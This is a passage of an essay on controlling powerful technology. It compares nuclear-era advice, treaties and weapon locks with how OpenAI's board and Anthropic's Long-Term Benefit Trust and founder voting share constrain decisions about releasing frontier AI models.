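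Stalin also wanted a bomb and, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, had begun a crash programme in August 1945. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin publicly supported strict international control, and the foreign minister, Molotov, added inspection to the Soviet proposals. Skobel'tsyn may have succeeded where Bohr failed because his advice helped his leaders win an argument and did not require them to stop building a bomb.

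On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's either. If so, the original report would have failed too, and Baruch's clause on the veto mainly gave Stalin an excuse to refuse. Bohr had hoped to approach the Soviets before Hiroshima, when the allies still needed each other. Nobody can say whether Stalin would have agreed then, but Soviet spies had already told him about the project, so an offer would have revealed little.

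### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's hearing

After the Soviet test in August 1949, some scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran America's nuclear programme, sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. In October all eight members present advised against the crash programme. They doubted that the existing design would work, and thought ordinary atomic bombs could already deter an attack.

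Six of them said America should never build the weapon, because its power had no limit and it could become a tool of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to promise not to build one either. They thought this promise might not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could detect the explosion.

Most of the agency's commissioners agreed with the committee, but the armed forces and leading members of Congress did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked three senior officials whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead after a meeting of about seven minutes. In the race model, a leader who expects the rival to cut corners makes this choice. The committee was right about the design, which did not work, but in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of a better one. The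 first full test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

It is hard to say whether Truman should have listened. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on American hydrogen bombs, later argued that the United States could have waited safely, because its atomic arsenal was so large and it would have had time to catch up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. Both could be right, because waiting might have done the United States little harm even if it didn't stop the Soviets.

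Oppenheimer suffered for his advice. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance. The charges concerned his past friendships with communists but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a month of hearings, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, calling his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the decision four to one in June 1954, a day before his clearance was due to expire.

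The commission based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations. It had some evidence, since he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, but the government had known this for years and kept taking his advice. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair. Any scientist who followed the hearing could conclude that giving unwelcome advice might end their career, and the government lost one of its best-informed advisers. The President's Science Advisory Committee later depended on the president's goodwill in the same way.

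### Civilian control and locks

Congress had more success in limiting who could handle the bomb. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the nuclear programme. Scientists from the wartime project lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon offered an alternative. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the programme to five civilian commissioners and put the president in charge of transferring weapons to the armed forces. The armed forces accepted this because they would still receive weapons and would have a liaison committee. The scientists had failed to influence the use of the bomb in 1945, but a year later their subject was no longer secret, so they could talk to newspapers and members of Congress.

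The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. In 1944 Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill that it would continue after the war until both countries agreed to stop, but Congress did not know this. The official American edition of Churchill's *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* notes that after Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Stimson had to ask the British for one.

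During the 1950s, presidents moved most finished nuclear weapons into military custody. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded in one case by a single American soldier with a rifle. In 1962, with his science adviser's support, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Some officers feared that the codes would not arrive during a war. The order was acceptable partly because it let the weapons stay near the front and exempted the navy's missile submarines.

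Locks keep a pilot or a thief from using a nuclear weapon, but they don't protect against a bad decision by the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Civilian control and locks made it more certain that only the president could decide, and left the country dependent on the president's judgement.

### What made the treaties acceptable

Treaties had to satisfy governments that could refuse to sign, and the test ban took years. In 1954 fallout from an American test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began to demand an end to testing. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva and designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts. But underground explosions can look like earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. By early 1963 America wanted seven a year and the Soviets would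 accept only three.

Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had come close to war over Cuba the previous autumn, avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them from a distance. It greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Each side could keep improving its weapons by testing underground, and America carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

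The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much more of most countries. Only the five that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, while the other members promised never to get one and to accept inspections. In return, they got help with nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, and many already had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection. They could leave with three months' notice. The treaty originally ran for only 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

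In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of long-range missile launchers. By then they had roughly equal power to destroy each other. Defences were expensive, and an enemy could overwhelm them by adding missiles. Satellites could count launchers and radars, so neither country had to let inspectors in. The agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands.

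| Treaty | How others can check it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Satellites, air samples and seismometers | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspectors | In force, but four nuclear-armed states are outside it |
| Limits on missile defence, 1972 | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Freeze on missile launchers, 1972 | Satellites | Expired in 1977; later treaties have also ended |

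The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty has replaced it, so the two largest arsenals have no binding limit. China, which has never accepted a binding limit, is adding warheads quickly. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force.

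### Did constraints do more than advice?

This history partly supports the view that constraints worked and advice did not. Churchill, Roosevelt and Truman rejected the most important advice they received, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably made a large difference. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances, cost and fear of starting a local arms race also held countries back, so the treaty was only part of the reason.

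But many of the ideas in the treaties came from advisers. Franck and colleagues suggested keeping "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium", and international inspectors now keep accounts of nuclear material in much the same way. Fermi and Rabi saw in 1949 that countries could enforce a limit on tests by watching for explosions. Scientists also argued for years that missile defences would fail and would make the arms race worse. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier in 1967. The premier rejected it angrily, but his government signed the treaty limiting missile defences five years later.

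The advisers were often right about the problem long before leaders would act on it, as Lawson was about the Bank of England, but they had much less influence over when leaders acted. The treaties came after frightening events, or once both sides had little to gain from refusing, and they mostly limited what leaders were ready to give up. This record is discouraging for an adviser who wants to stop a particular decision, but more encouraging for someone who works out a method of control, publishes it and can wait twenty years.

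The consultants were also partly right to doubt inspection. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it close to buildings they had regularly visited. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection powers, but these apply only to countries that accept them.

### How artificial intelligence differs

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look to the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They note that many early proposals for controlling nuclear energy began with the fact that it has both peaceful and dangerous uses. AI does too, and in both cases the uses are hard to separate, but several differences limit the comparison.

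Only a few governments could build a bomb in the 1940s, whereas private companies build frontier AI models and sell them to millions of customers. A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI, because few companies can make them and training a frontier model takes a great many. But copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer chips than training required.

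Nuclear tests are also visible from a distance. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving customers. An agreement to limit AI training would therefore probably need inspectors inside data centres or monitoring devices in the chips. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on even a handful of inspections a year, so their treaty left out the tests that required inspections.

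## How AI companies have tried to bind themselves

Governments have not agreed to inspect one another's data centres, so some of the limits on frontier AI developers are self-imposed. An ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders, who mostly want profit. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought this was a poor safeguard for a dangerous technology. Both companies tried to combine empowering with constraining, by giving people they trusted control and somebody the legal power to replace them. OpenAI's directors used that power in November 2023, and within a week most of the directors who had used it had left the board.

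### A charity in charge of a business

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. A non-profit has no shareholders, so its directors are bound to serve its stated purpose, which for OpenAI was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead.

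Donors gave OpenAI only about $130 million, far less than training large models cost. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' profits at 100 times their investment. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and most directors could not own any of it. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had promised many billions more by 2023, but it had no seat on the board.

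On paper this was an unusually strong constraint. The board could dismiss the chief executive at any time, no investor could outvote it, and the directors chose their own successors.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. Three other directors had left that year and had not been replaced, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed him and removed Brockman as chairman. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker recalls in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), but gave no examples. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. Brockman resigned the same day.

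Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors instead asked Dario Amodei whether he would become chief executive and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

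On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the board resign. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The letter claimed that the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Even Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

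Microsoft, the investors and the staff had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but they controlled things the company could not do without. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use its models. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Employees could leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made that threat believable because they could continue much the same work together.

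If the directors had refused to give in, they would have kept legal control of an organisation with few staff, while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft, where the non-profit's board had no power. By Monday, refusing would probably have ended the board's influence over the technology as surely as giving in did.

It is less clear whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. Fortune writes that they reportedly acted partly out of concern for safety. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety. The two explanations overlap, since a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether the company's products are safe. Toner later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

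The board also used its power badly by giving employees no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. With such evidence, more of them might have supported the board, so the episode doesn't prove that no board could dismiss a popular chief executive. The board didn't lose everything, either. Altman accepted the independent review, and neither he nor Brockman returned to the board immediately. Altman rejoined in March 2024, after the review.

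Berlin's civil servants and workers defeated an illegal coup in 1920 by refusing to obey Kapp, and OpenAI's employees used the same kind of power to defeat a lawful decision. People whose cooperation a leader needs can use that power to protect whatever they want, whether or not that means upholding the rules.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under this first plan, OpenAI's non-profit would have owned shares in the business but given up control of it.

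The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is registered, enforce charity law and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors, Stokel-Walker reports.

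An agreement with California's attorney general lets the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's safety tests. Delaware's attorney general obtained a promise that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI must also give notice before making major changes to how it is governed.

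The committee's veto is much narrower than the power to dismiss Altman, which should make it easier to use. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign over his dismissal, but fewer would probably resign over a two-month delay to a model. However, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to choose to step in.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are more separate from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who disputed part of Ngo's history, joined it in September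 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Musk had tried to stop the restructuring in court. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business for their own benefit. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change while the case went on, partly because it was unclear whether Musk's gifts had come with conditions a court could enforce. The suit had not undone the restructuring by November 2026, when the Foundation and the public benefit corporation were both still in place.

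The attorneys general got more from OpenAI than Musk did, without a trial. The law made them responsible for protecting the charity, and OpenAI wanted their approval before it went ahead. Musk was a former donor who owned a competing AI company, which made it easy to doubt his motives. The two states can also continue to monitor OpenAI. Rob Bonta, who negotiated California's conditions, sued the company a year later over the attack on Hugging Face.

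### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, but its founders did not think this was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the different interests properly. A person harmed by an Anthropic model could not bring that claim, though they could bring others.

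In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who designed the trust, the trustees would gain the power over time to elect a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic recently announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined it.

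This is a narrow form of guardianship. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees. They may have picked people who share the company's mission, but their involvement also makes it harder to be sure that the trustees are independent.

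For three years, outsiders had trouble telling how much power the trust had. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critic complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. On 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the founding agreement was still secret and that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. At the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote.

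### Control after the stock market listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
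| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's seven drafts of the filing and finds no such share in the first. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. The share does not expire, and issuing more stock to the public does not dilute it.

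Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the votes. The seven together own about 10% of the company, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports. If they also hold a tenth of the Class A votes, their total is

50.1% + 0.1 × 49.9% ≈ 55%

If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their special share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A serious disagreement between them would therefore give public investors real influence for the first time.

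Investors accepted these terms. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. The listing raised a record of more than $107 billion, including private sales to other companies, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

### Stopping a release, dismissing the chief executive, changing the rules

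The table compares who could take three important decisions at the two companies.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a risky release | The chief executive, or the Foundation's safety committee against his wishes | Management, or a majority of the board against its wishes |
| Remove the chief executive | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | A majority of the board |
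| Change the rules | OpenAI, within its agreements with two states | For the trust's powers, the founders and employees together |

Anthropic's trust can't stop a release itself. Its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they would have to work through the directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to let the board decide whether to stop a release.

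According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, though many other reports say it chooses four. Shareholders elect another three, which in practice means the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove this person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to the same report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

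Suppose that the founders want to release a model, that their three directors support them, and that the trustees think the model is too dangerous. To stop the release, the trust needs all three of its own directors and the seventh. If each of the three has an 80% chance of voting to stop it and the seventh has a 50% chance, and they decide independently, the chance of getting all four votes is

0.8³ × 0.5 ≈ 26%

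If the trust could choose the seventh director freely, and this person were as likely to agree as the other three, the chance that all four would agree would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But directors try to persuade one another, and one of the directors the founders chose might change sides. The trust could also replace its three directors with people who share its view, but by then the model might be on sale. Holding back a model is far easier when management wants to do it, because management doesn't need a vote.

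To dismiss Dario Amodei, the trust would also need the votes of four directors, because the prospectus gives it no direct power to remove him, as NDTV Profit points out. OpenAI's board removed Altman with four votes of six, including one from a co-founder.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Before the listing, according to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to do this without the trust's consent, though the unpublished agreements may have. Founders and employees could now defeat the trust by voting, much as OpenAI's executives and staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

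The trust will matter more once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. KSL explains that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. This slows hostile takeovers, but it also slows the removal of directors who have done badly. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

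### The case for protecting the founders

The main argument for this structure is that it lets Anthropic give up money for safety. If ordinary shareholders controlled the company, they could replace directors who delayed a profitable model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a place for public debate, but he offered so much money that their duty to shareholders left them little choice about selling. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interests too.

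According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic has also warned investors in a filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, and described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This warning makes it hard for anyone who buys shares afterwards to complain if the company puts safety first.

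The founders' voting share also avoids one cause of OpenAI's crisis, which was that the directors had the formal power while Altman had the staff's loyalty. Anthropic's founders have both, so a similar fight is less likely. But this is an advantage only when the founders are right. When they are wrong, the trustees are best placed to stop them, and the trustees have neither the staff's loyalty nor a secure majority on the board.

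Some critics object to any structure that frees directors from the owners' control. Fried, a law professor, told Fortune that OpenAI had copied the mistake Unilever made with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let an independent board protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements. Seven American states responded by selling nearly $1 billion of investments in Unilever. Fried complained that the board's members could do whatever they liked, regardless of the cost to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

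Later events suggest he overstated their power. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there, and the independent board failed to stop the sale. Like OpenAI's directors, the board had authority over the mission, but someone else controlled the assets.

### Who measures the public benefit?

A public benefit corporation's purpose restrains it only if somebody can tell when the company has failed to serve that purpose. Delaware law requires a report to shareholders at least every two years, but the directors choose the goals in it and the standards for measuring them, and they don't have to ask an outsider to check. Outsiders can judge a central bank by the inflation figures, but they have no similar measure of whether Anthropic has benefited humanity.

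Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Anthropic has already dropped one expensive promise, its pledge to pause. Its directors could defend dropping the pledge as serving the mission, since the company believes the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, but they could defend keeping it just as easily.

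Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the filing. He says Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. At the listing price, their shares were worth nearly $150 billion, or about $21 billion each. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2.1 billion. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $430 million. The promise probably makes them less greedy, but it may not make them more willing to delay, because the causes they care about would bear the rest of the loss.

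According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the filing includes an admission that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. The filing can do little to address the possibility that their interests also differ from the public's.

The listing may help with the problem of measurement. Gadinis expects investors to ask many more questions, and Anthropic to answer them because the law requires it and because it wants investors' trust. Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, so exaggerating a model's safety has become riskier. But investors will mostly ask about dangers that could hurt the share price, and they may pay less attention to dangers that fall mainly on other people.

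### Who would carry out the order?

If Anthropic's trustees won four votes and the board ordered management to withdraw a model that brings in much of the company's revenue, Dario Amodei might obey. If he refused, the board could dismiss him, but the outcome would then depend on people with no seat on the board. Engineers would have to shut the model down, and employees, many of whom the listing has made rich, would have to decide whether to work for his successor. They could easily find jobs at OpenAI or follow the founders into a new company, just as the founders left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic.

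Anthropic's staff might support the trust. Many of them joined because they were worried about AI, and they would be more likely to accept an order that hurt the company if they knew in advance what would trigger it. The trustees could publish the test results that would lead them to act and agree on a temporary chief executive before they need one. They could also ask to hear directly from METR's evaluators, which would give them evidence to show the staff. OpenAI's directors had done nothing comparable before they dismissed Altman. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but by the following Monday almost nobody at the company would work for them.
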